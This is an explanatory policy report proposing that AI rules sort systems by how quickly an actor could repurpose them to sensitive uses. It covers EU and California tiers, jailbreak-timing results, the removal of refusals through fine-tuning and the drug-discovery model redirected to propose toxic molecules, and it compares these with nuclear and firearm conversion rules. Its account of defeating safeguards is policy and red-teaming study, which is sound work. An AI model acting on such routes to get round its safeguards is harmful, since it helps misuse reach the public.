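# Sorting AI systems by how quickly they can be turned to dangerous uses

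## How AI rules sort systems, and how a system can be redirected

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort systems into tiers and attach heavier duties to the higher ones. Most rules for the largest models use existence-based tiers, in which the duties apply once a system of a certain size or capability exists, however hard it is to misuse. Readiness-based tiers would instead sort systems by how much time and effort a person would need to turn them to a dangerous or otherwise sensitive use.

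### Tiers and triggers

A regulatory tier is a class of AI systems or companies that have the same duties. A trigger is the fact that puts a system or company in that class. In *Drawing Lines* (2023), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models compares AI tiers to tax brackets, where income is the trigger and a higher rate is the result. In *Risk Tiers* (2025), Caputo, Campos and colleagues propose that rule-makers decide in advance how to respond to each tier, with responses ranging from filtering a system's answers to halting development. They would also base tiers on expected harm, which combines a harm's likelihood and severity.

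Nobody can yet measure an AI model's expected harm with much confidence, so lawmakers use proxies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. Four triggers for regulation are common.

**Training compute** is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. In the European Union, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, now defunct, also used the higher figure.

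Compute is a practical measure because people know how to count it, as Bommasani points out, and a developer can estimate it before training begins and so knows which duties to expect. But it is only loosely linked to harm. The count is the same whether the developer keeps the model private or gives it away, and changes after training can alter a model's behaviour a great deal while adding almost nothing to the total. Every compute-based regime in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches its duties to training rather than to inference, the running of a finished model.

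**Tested capability** is closer than compute to what lawmakers worry about. EU law formally treats compute only as a stand-in for capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if tests and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities". A model above the compute threshold is presumed to have them, but the Commission can release it from the tier if it is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In the United States, Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that an executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order describes the scheme as voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing.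 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own safety frameworks, in which reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger security.

Capability tests can only give a lower bound on what a model can do, as Caputo and colleagues acknowledge. Passing a test for a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, but a model may fail only because it was tested poorly.

The EU classifies AI systems as "high-risk" mainly by their intended use, so the same technology can fall inside or outside that tier. In the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs for a recruiter is high-risk, but a tool that reads the same CV and advises the applicant on how to improve it is not. A third tool, which only files incoming CVs in a searchable database, falls within the listed area of employment but is exempt because its task is narrow. Putting a human in charge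 of the final decision does not lower the classification, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

**Size of developer** is the simplest trigger to check. SB 53 places extra duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Bommasani rejects this kind of trigger, arguing that young companies built many of the most influential models, while a large firm may build only narrow ones. The objection is weaker against SB 53, which applies the revenue test only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. Even so, California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

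The duties range from paperwork to a check before sale. The table draws on the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a guide to the EU's AI Act, and on AGORA's copy of SB 53.

| Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|
| EU: high-risk system | Show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements; register it in an EU database; manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight |
| EU: general-purpose model | Document the model; respect copyright; publish a summary of the training content |
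| EU: general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same, and also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack |
| California: frontier developer | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California: large frontier developer | The same, and also publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use |

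Some of these duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for the EU's listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 but left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. A developer assessing its model's risks may well consider how easily someone could misuse it, but that ease does not determine the model's row in the table.

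### How developers make and offer a model

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, translating and programming. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. They start with a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they determine the model's behaviour. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

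Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not trained for any particular task. The developer then trains it further, with much less compute, to make it useful and well behaved. The developer may show the model worked examples, or reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they dislike. This stage includes safety training, in which the developer adjusts the weights until the model declines certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

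The public generally uses systems built around one or more models. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. One of those parts may be a filter, a separate program that blocks harmful requests or answers. Safeguards are measures that stop a system from giving harmful help. They include filters, which are in the software around the model, and trained refusals, which are in the model's weights.

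The location matters because developers offer models in two ways. In a hosted service, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partner controls, and customers send requests over the internet through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The host can watch for misuse, tighten the filter and close a customer's account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. The download includes the trained refusals but need not include the developer's filter, and there is no account to close. The *Glossary* of the NTIA, a US government agency that has studied open models, adds that users of such models can remove superficial safeguards and run the model with more permissions than its developer intended.

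### Three ways to redirect a finished system

Building a model is slow and expensive, but anyone who wants to put it to a new use starts from the finished model and can redirect it in three ways.

Re-prompting means redirecting a model by changing its instructions but not its weights. Suppose a company has an assistant that answers employees' questions about holidays and expenses. A manager instructs it to score job applicants' CVs against a job description and list the best ten. No programmer is involved and the model is unchanged, but in the EU it now has a high-risk use. Data Protection Report gives the creation of an agent to sift CVs as an ordinary example of this. The person giving the instructions can also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a folder of files, to extend what it can do without changing its weights.

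Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights. A hospital group might fine-tune a general-purpose model on a large collection of X-rays and scans so that it reads them better. The developer used the same kind of process to adjust the model's weights so that it behaves well, and later training can change them again, whether or not the person doing it means to.

A system can also be redirected by changing who can run the model and on what terms, while its weights and instructions can stay the same. For example, a clinic that cannot send patients' records to an outside company cannot use a hosted model. If the developer releases the weights, the clinic can download them and run the model in its own building. This keeps the records private, but the developer can no longer see what the model is doing. Access can also change against the developer's wishes, through theft,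 which is why SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights.

The routes combine. A download, for example, gives its new owner a free hand to fine-tune.

Existing laws partly address redirection. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must repeat the pre-sale check on a high-risk system after a substantial change to the system or its purpose, and a user who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's duties, as the law firm Freshfields explains. In California, a substantially modified frontier model needs a new transparency report. These rules apply when the change happens or afterwards, and they rely on people obeying the law, which the manager with the CVs may well do but someone planning an attack will not.

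### What counts as a sensitive use

A use is sensitive if lawmakers or developers put special restrictions on it because of the harm it can do. The range is wide.

The European Commission gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and large, sophisticated cyberattacks as examples of systemic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One way it could do so is by giving expert-level help with making a weapon. The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form elsewhere, so only the help a model adds counts.

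The uses at the other end are lawful and common. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers eight areas. It includes screening job applicants, scoring people's credit, pricing life and health insurance, watching students for cheating during tests, ranking emergency calls and helping officials examine asylum claims. Employers screened applicants and banks assessed credit long before AI. The restrictions exist because a carelessly built or biased system can deprive thousands of people of jobs or loans in the same way.

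The EU bans some uses that fall between the two, such as social scoring, even though they are not weapons. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have also covered systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material.

The same model can be very close to one of these sensitive uses and far from another. Developers train their models to refuse help with weapons, so a person who wants that help has to get past a safeguard, and may also find that the model does not know enough. Developers have little reason to train a model to refuse to read a CV, so redirecting it to that use takes about as long as typing the instruction.

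Existing triggers mostly don't account for this distance. The capability frameworks and compute thresholds set out what developers must do as their models improve, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that they contain little about who else may obtain the capability. That criticism is slightly too harsh, since both the EU and California require some developers to guard their models against theft, but it is fair about how the rules sort systems. Caputo and colleagues likewise want tiers to reflect likely users' abilities and the setting in which they act, as well as what the model can do in a test.

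Two AI models can have the same training compute and the same scores on every test of dangerous capability but differ in how easily they can be misused. One company might offer its model only as a hosted service, check who its customers are, and use a filter that has held up well against determined testers. Another might publish its model's weights online, with refusals that a little further training would remove. A malicious user might need months to get dangerous help from the first model but only minutes with the second. Rules that sort by compute or tested capability alone would put both models in the same tier, which raises the question of whether the law should treat them alike.

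## What "time to repurpose" measures

The months and minutes in that comparison are repurposing times. A system's repurposing time is the shortest time a given actor with given resources would need to adapt it to a specified sensitive use, at a specified standard of performance. Nuclear inspectors already use a similar estimate for uranium and plutonium.

### The parts of the definition

The time it takes to repurpose a model depends on the model, the safeguards around it, the use someone has in mind, what counts as success, who is trying, and how sure of succeeding they need to be. For the same model, changing any one of these other factors can cut the time from hours to minutes.

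The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, in this case requests about biological misuse. Finding one took them 10 minutes on the older system and more than 7 hours on the newer one.

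The intended use matters about as much. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same team's work, Davies describes a single model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The developer had focused its defenses on biological misuse.

Testers also set different standards of success. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). They then plot the time a tester has spent against the number of requests fulfilled. On such a curve, the time to repurpose a model may range from minutes for a use that takes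 one good answer to weeks for a project that takes fifty.

Actors differ in skill, money and preparation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four types: ordinary users who rely on what others have published, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors who can match an AI developer's expertise and computing power. Clymer and colleagues base their analysis on a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The UK AI Security Institute's experts developed an attack in seven hours, and the Institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one.

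Repurposing time depends partly on the testers' preparation, which is easy to overlook. The 10-minute result was quick partly because the testers reused a public attack they already knew, whereas they had to develop one for the newer system. The gap between the two times therefore reflects what the testers had ready as well as how good the safeguards were. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". Anyone who reports a repurposing time should state the point from which it is measured.

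Time to repurpose is defined by the fastest route open to the actor. Suppose a customer would need 200 hours to redirect a hosted model by re-prompting it, but only three hours by fine-tuning it through a service the host sells. The repurposing time is then three hours, however good the defences against prompting are. For a customer the host doesn't allow to fine-tune, it is 200 hours.

### A formal version

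Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give an exact definition for fine-tuning. Let θ stand for the weights that the developer released, and L for the loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at the attacker's task. An attack A is a complete procedure for changing the weights, one update at a time, and θₜ stands for the weights after t updates. The hitting time of the attack is

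τ(θ; A) = inf { t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε }

Here ε is the standard of success, and E averages over any randomness in the attack. For a set of whole numbers, "inf" (infimum) is the smallest member. The hitting time is therefore the first update at which the model's average performance on the task meets that standard. If it never does, the hitting time is infinite.

An attacker can choose between attacks. For a family F of them, the time that matters is

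τ(θ; F) = inf { τ(θ; A) : A in F }

If a family contains three attacks that take 90, 400 and 2,000 updates, its time to repurpose is 90 updates. A fourth attack could lower that figure but not raise it, so the estimated time to repurpose a fixed set of weights can only fall or stay the same as people discover new attacks.

Rosati and colleagues use "certificate" to mean a guarantee that the time to repurpose is at least a given value. A certificate is attack-relative if it covers one attack, and robust if it covers every attack in a larger family.

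A regulator would have to adapt this in a few ways. The formula counts updates, and how long an update takes depends on the attacker's hardware. It also leaves out the cost of any preparation before the first update, which Rosati and colleagues say a certificate about computing cost would have to specify. This is a serious gap, since in their experiments cheap preparation made some models recover much faster. Finally, an average loss is not the same as a chance of success. A version for every route, including re-prompting and changes of access, would measure t in hours and set a required probability q:

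T = inf { t : some route in F has at least a probability q of meeting the standard by time t }

F is now the set of all routes open to the actor, and T is the repurposing time.

### Why a successful test gives only an upper bound

The UK AI Security Institute's experts broke a system's safeguards in about seven hours, so its repurposing time for people like them was at most about seven hours. It could be shorter, since someone else might know a method that takes 20 minutes.

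If the law lightens a company's duties because its system takes more than seven hours to repurpose, the regulator needs some assurance that no route open to the relevant actors is quicker. One successful attempt proves an upper bound on the time needed, but a lower bound must hold for every route, including those nobody has thought of. Tests can therefore give a regulator good grounds for moving a system into a stricter tier, but much weaker grounds for moving it into a lighter one.

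Failed attacks still provide some evidence of how hard a model is to repurpose. FAR.AI ran the same automated search against four leading models and measured the effort in dollars. Jailbreaking the weakest model cost $58 across all domains and $24 in the cyber domain alone. The search found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. In Rosati and colleagues' terms, this estimate is an attack-relative bound. FAR.AI says the result is "not a certificate of safety". It had held back some attacks, and for some models an expert's involvement increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

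The evidence on open-weight models is thinner. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of tampering, meaning deliberate changes to the model itself. They knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release. Even one standard kind of fine-tuning attack has several settings, such as how long it runs, so a single trial tests only one of many possible versions.

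Clymer and colleagues offer a practical substitute for proof. The developer hires a red team to try to defeat the safeguards. The team's members must be more competent on average than the novices the developer is worried about, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums if they succeed. If they need a month, a typical novice probably needs longer. Because this argument compares people rather than attacks, it can fail if one expert publishes a shortcut that novices can follow, so a repurposing time established this way needs a date. For the same reason, the red team would keep working after release and search for attacks that other people have shared or put up for sale.

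A mathematical bound can also be in the wrong direction. Rosati and colleagues derive how many updates are sufficient, under certain conditions, for a model to recover a removed ability. They point out that this is an upper bound on the attack time, so it doesn't guarantee any resistance.

### Capability, task length, waiting and risk

A model's capability, meaning what it can do without its safeguards, is a poor guide to how long those safeguards last. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers had done on their safeguards.

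Another common measure, task length, is also stated in minutes or hours. The institute uses it for cyber tasks. It is the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model itself might do eight hours' worth of expert work in a few minutes. Task length doesn't show whether a stranger would need ten minutes or a month to make the model do that work for a criminal.

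Time to capability is how long it will take an actor to obtain a capability that the systems now available to it lack, either through further training or by waiting for others to release it. In 2025 the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Someone may therefore wait half a year for an open model to catch up (time to capability) and then need only minutes to redirect it (repurposing time). A rule-maker who confuses the two could conclude that an open model takes a long time to repurpose because it took a long time to be released.

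Risk also takes in how many people try, how long they persist and how much damage they do. Clymer and colleagues write the yearly risk from one kind of misuse as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if someone spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how the time people are willing to spend varies. Safeguards enter through p(t), because they add time to the project. Suppose that a plan takes 100 answers from the model and a novice can use ten a day. Without safeguards the novice has all the answers on day 10. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days in total, the novice has the same answers, and so the same chance of success, on day 30.

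How much those 20 days help depends on f(t). They would prevent most of the harm if nearly everyone gave up after two weeks, but very little if attackers were willing to spend a year. Two systems with the same repurposing time can therefore pose quite different risks. The UK AI Security Institute also cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request does not show that the answer was accurate or that a novice could follow it.

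### Suppressed and absent capabilities

A suppressed capability is one a model has but is trained or filtered not to show, while an absent capability is one it never acquired, for instance because the developer left the relevant data out of training. The two can look the same from the outside. To tell them apart, a developer can test a version of the model that will answer every request, which Clymer and colleagues call the "pre-mitigation" assistant.

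When a capability is suppressed, an attacker only has to get past a safeguard, and the repurposing time is how long that takes. When it is absent, Tse and colleagues note, nobody can reactivate it because the model never learned it. An attacker would have to teach it to the model, which makes the delay a time to capability, or supply the missing information along with the request. Tse and colleagues warn that leaving data out of training does not protect against an attacker who supplies the information.

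Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this tends to hide the knowledge rather than delete it, so a developer may report that a capability is absent when it is only suppressed.

An ability that returns after a little training was not necessarily there all along, so speed alone cannot settle whether a model already had it. Rosati and colleagues construct a very simple model whose output carries no information about the right answers to a task, yet which learns the task perfectly in a single update. The example is artificial, but it rules out any general guarantee that a model that lacks the information will be slow to learn it.

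This affects how a regulator should test open-weight and hosted models. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and a hosted model by how it behaves with its safeguards in place. Judging a hosted model this way is reasonable as long as its weights stay private.

### Chance, clock time and labour

Suppose each attempt to redirect a system takes 20 minutes and independently has a 1 in 30 chance of success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (29/30)ⁿ.

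| Time spent by one person | Attempts | Chance of success so far |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 | 3% |
| 7 hours | 21 | 51% |
| 24 hours | 72 | 91% |
| 29 hours 40 minutes | 89 | 95% |

Suppose the law sets the boundary between tiers at 24 hours. With the same attacker, the same system would fall on the fast side if the standard is an even chance of success, which takes seven hours, but on the slow side if the standard is 95%, which takes nearly 30. A legal boundary in hours is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies a probability of success. For severe harms, there is a good case for a low probability, since an attacker with a 10% chance of success is already a problem.

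Ten people working in parallel would make 90 attempts in three hours, reaching 95% about ten times sooner than one person, but the labour would be practically unchanged at 30 person-hours. Clock time matters to a defender trying to react, while labour is closer to a measure of the resources the attack takes. Automating the attempts widens the gap between the two, because a program can make thousands of attempts while its owner sleeps. Some work can't be divided this way. In Rosati and colleagues' definition, each update starts from the result of the one before, so ten people can't split the updates of a single run between them.

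Real attempts are rarely independent of one another. People get faster as they learn from their failures, but they may lose time when a host closes their accounts. Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to count the time lost to a ban without stopping the test. The developer tells the tester when a ban would have happened, then increases the tester's recorded time by a separate estimate of how long it takes to get a new account.

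By the same arithmetic, a method that works one time in 30 would fail 89 times in a row only about 5% of the time. A team that has failed 89 times in a row can therefore be fairly confident that its method works less than one time in 30, but it has learned nothing about the methods it didn't try.

All these figures measure the time to the first success. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, the next harmful request may take only as long as typing it. With open weights, Tse and colleagues explain, a capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy, which an ordinary user then only has to download and run. A host that discovers a jailbreak can fix the system and force attackers to start again, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies people already have. A regulator who sets a tier by the time to first success therefore measures how hard the system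 was for the first person to misuse, although most of the people who misuse it may come later.

### A test case from drug discovery

The best-known example of quickly redirecting an AI system involves a drug-discovery model rather than a chatbot. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to search for new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited it to speak in 2021 about how people might misuse such technology, and its researchers tried using their own model to design toxic molecules. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that less than six hours after the team started the model on an in-house server, it had generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the team's chosen threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents and new structures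 that the software predicted to be more toxic.

| Part of the definition | In this case |
|---|---|
| Starting system | The company's existing molecule generator, together with existing software for predicting toxicity |
| Actor | Specialists in drug discovery, working with their own tools |
| Sensitive use | Proposing toxic molecules |
| Standard of success | Predicted scores within a threshold that the team chose |
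| Time | Under six hours for 40,000 molecules |

Six hours is an upper bound on the computer's running time for 40,000 molecules, and a loose one if the standard is a single molecule, because the first must have appeared earlier. It doesn't measure the researchers' own hours or include the work of building the generator and the toxicity models, which the company had done for ordinary medical reasons. The hardware was modest by any account. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes it as a 2015 MacBook, though the published text describes the in-house server.

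An outsider would have needed longer. The team withheld details of its approach, and Ekins recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. But the team said that its generator resembled readily available open-source software, so a skilled outsider would not have had to start from nothing.

*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) describes the 40,000 molecules as highly toxic, but their toxicity was only predicted. Nobody synthesised or tested them. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that the exercise showed how easily people can redirect such a system, not how toxic its products are. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) calls the result a wake-up call but adds that chemical weapons already existed without AI,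 and that a new structure is a less practical starting point than a known agent.

This company's repurposing time was under six hours if the sensitive use is producing a list of molecules that software predicts to be toxic. The exercise did not measure how long it would take to produce a chemical weapon. Anderljung and Hazell observe that a newly designed toxin is a problem only if someone can make and distribute it, and that export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention focus on access to the chemicals themselves. A rule-maker could reasonably base a tier on either use.

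## Older rules that sort by conversion time: nuclear material and firearms

Two older sets of rules classify things by how quickly someone could turn them into weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, estimates how long it would take to make bomb parts from each kind of nuclear material. Under United States firearms law, an object's status can depend on whether someone could "readily" convert it into a working gun. Inspectors and courts have worked with these rules for decades, so the difficulties of applying them are well known.

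### Conversion times for nuclear material

A country can use nuclear technology to generate electricity or to make bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material they hold. The IAEA calls this system of declarations, measurements and inspections "safeguards", a different sense of the word from the safeguards on an AI model. The system's stated objective is the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of material from peaceful uses.

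That objective requires two numbers, an amount and a time. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 above its natural level of about 0.7%. A significant quantity contains 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched, meaning at least 20% uranium-235, and 75 kg if it is less enriched.

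Conversion time is the time a country would need to turn a material into the finished metal components of a nuclear explosive. The table lists the IAEA's estimates alongside its goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the physicist Thomas Cochran quotes these goals from an earlier edition of the glossary.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
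|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides; also mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The order depends on how much work remains before the material can be used in a weapon. Metal only needs shaping, while an oxide must first be turned into metal. Irradiated fuel has been used in a reactor and contains intensely radioactive waste, so a plant has to separate out the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment. The IAEA says fresh weapons-usable material takes "less time and effort" to convert than the same kind of material in spent fuel. Readiness-based tiers for AI would also be based on the time and effort needed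 for conversion.

Conversion times help determine how often inspectors have to visit. A yearly check may be enough for a store of low-enriched uranium, but plutonium metal could become bomb parts within ten days. Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how large a loss they need to be able to notice. A country could take that much all at once, which frequent visits should catch. If it removes a little at a time, the loss may show up only when inspectors balance the accounts for the whole period.

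### Why the IAEA assumes a prepared adversary

The estimates are short because they assume that the country has everything else ready. All the conversion and manufacturing facilities exist, and engineers have tested the processes, for example by making dummy components from a substitute material. They have also built and tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts. The estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material to the conversion plant and to assemble the device afterwards. The IAEA has thus specified most of what a repurposing time requires: an actor (a well-prepared state), a standard of success (a set of finished metal parts), and an explicit starting point.

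Few countries are anywhere near this well prepared. The IAEA still based its inspection criteria on the assumption because it could not rule out the necessary capabilities in any country, whatever else it knew about that country. This is sensible, because much of the preparation involves no nuclear material, and inspectors who mainly count nuclear material could easily miss it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly close to research sites that the IAEA was already inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress.

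Treating every country as fully prepared is expensive, and the IAEA has partly moved away from it. It now draws up a plan for each country, taking into account the country's nuclear industry, its technical capabilities and the routes by which it could obtain weapons material. When the IAEA analyses these routes, it deliberately does not judge whether the government wants a bomb. It can also inspect less intensively where it has concluded that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

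### Whether detection can be timely

Cochran checked the shortest conversion time, 7–10 days, against history. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in July 1945, so he considers 7–10 days a reasonable estimate for a prepared state today. He objects that the detection goal for the same material is a month, because a country could remove plutonium metal the day after an inspection and have finished components almost three weeks before the next one. He adds that tight budgets and resistance from member countries made actual inspections even less frequent than the goals required.

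A ten-day goal would not solve the problem. IAEA staff have to report to the agency's Board of Governors, which can then report to the UN Security Council, and Cochran thinks ten days is too short for the paperwork, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. The response time (the time defenders need to detect a redirection and act on it) is therefore longer than the conversion time. More frequent inspections can shorten only the time needed for detection.

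Cochran also argues that a material's conversion time depends on what else the country owns. Irradiated fuel has a conversion time of 1–3 months because someone must first extract the plutonium. A reprocessing plant already does this every day, and some of the plutonium could go missing within the margin of error in the plant's accounts. For example, a plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium, and the accounts at such plants typically fail to balance by 0.5–1%. That is 4–8 kg a year, or up to one significant quantity. Cochran would therefore give irradiated fuel in a country with a reprocessing plant the same conversion time as pure compounds. The Office of Technology Assessment also reported that, at plants that process much more than 100 tons a year, the IAEA's accounting methods appeared unable to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium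 per year with high confidence.

For the materials that can be turned into weapons fastest, Cochran proposes a ban rather than relying on timely inspection, because he believes no inspector could be quick enough. He would forbid countries without nuclear weapons to hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He would also ban enrichment plants and reprocessing in those countries, even on a small scale.

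The Office of Technology Assessment judged the inspection system more favorably. Inspectors also use physical barriers, surveillance and checks on a plant's design, so judging them only by how precisely they account for material underestimates them, though nobody can say by how much. Inspections cannot stop a country from stockpiling material legally and then leaving the system, but they make it much harder to misuse an inspected plant without detection, and slowing a country down has some value in itself. The office considered secret plants a bigger problem than imprecise accounts at known ones. It also observed that inspectors might prove a violation but can never prove compliance, a limitation that tests of AI safeguards share.

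These assessments are from 1995 and 2005, before the IAEA had fully developed its country-by-country plans. But the 2022 glossary still gives the conversion times that Cochran examined, and it isn't clear that diplomats can now respond within ten days.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

A related measure, breakout time, became famous through negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. It is how long a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to do so. It excludes the time needed to make the metal parts and the rest of the weapon.

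Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) a country has, how good they are, and what it feeds into them. Most of the enrichment work comes early in the process, so a country that stockpiles low-enriched uranium, perhaps for entirely civil purposes, has already done most of it. Cochran calculates that starting with reactor fuel containing 4% uranium-235, instead of natural uranium, can cut the enrichment work for one significant quantity by more than 80% if the operator is willing to waste some of the uranium. A plant that would need a year with natural uranium would then need about two months.

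In its 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to run far fewer centrifuges, keep only a small amount of low-enriched uranium and enrich it no further than power reactors need. The American government expected this to lengthen breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, which would give other countries more time to respond.

The year of warning depended on limits that either side could abandon. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The breakout time shrank as Iran installed better centrifuges and enriched its uranium further, and by 2024 American officials estimated it at one or two weeks. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted returned that September.

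### Guns that someone can "readily" convert

The US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms businesses to hold a licence, keep records of sales, run background checks on buyers and, if they make or import guns, mark them with serial numbers. Its definition of a firearm includes any weapon that "may readily be converted to expel a projectile by the action of an explosive". The definition creates only two classes, firearms and everything else, and the class of an unfinished gun often depends on whether it can "readily" be converted.

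Congress did not define "readily" in minutes or hours. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court accepted that a machine gun was readily restorable even though the work would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. Another appeals court held in 2006 that the word can refer to time or to how someone does the work, depending on context. The Justice Department cites the 2006 decision in the Federal Register (2022) to defend a new rule on unfinished guns.

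The rule came from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the Act. To decide whether someone can readily finish a gun, ATF considers the time, ease, expertise and equipment involved and whether the missing parts are available. It also considers the cost, how much of the object has to change, and whether the work would ruin it.

ATF also looks at what the seller supplies with the object. An unfinished pistol frame, the part that houses the firing mechanism, counts as a firearm if a company sells it with a template that lets the buyer finish it quickly with common hand tools. A supplier needs no licence to sell the same unfinished frame to a gun manufacturer without the template. Raw material, such as a plain block of metal, never counts, so the test does not cover everything a skilled machinist could turn into a gun.

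Critics of such tests say that nobody can obey them because the answer depends on who does the work. In a 2015 case about ammunition magazines, the challengers argued that how readily a magazine can be converted depends on a person's knowledge, skill and tools. The appeals court replied that similar wording had been in federal law since 1994 and that nothing in the record showed it had confused anyone. This is reasonable evidence that people can follow the wording, but it doesn't settle whose skill counts.

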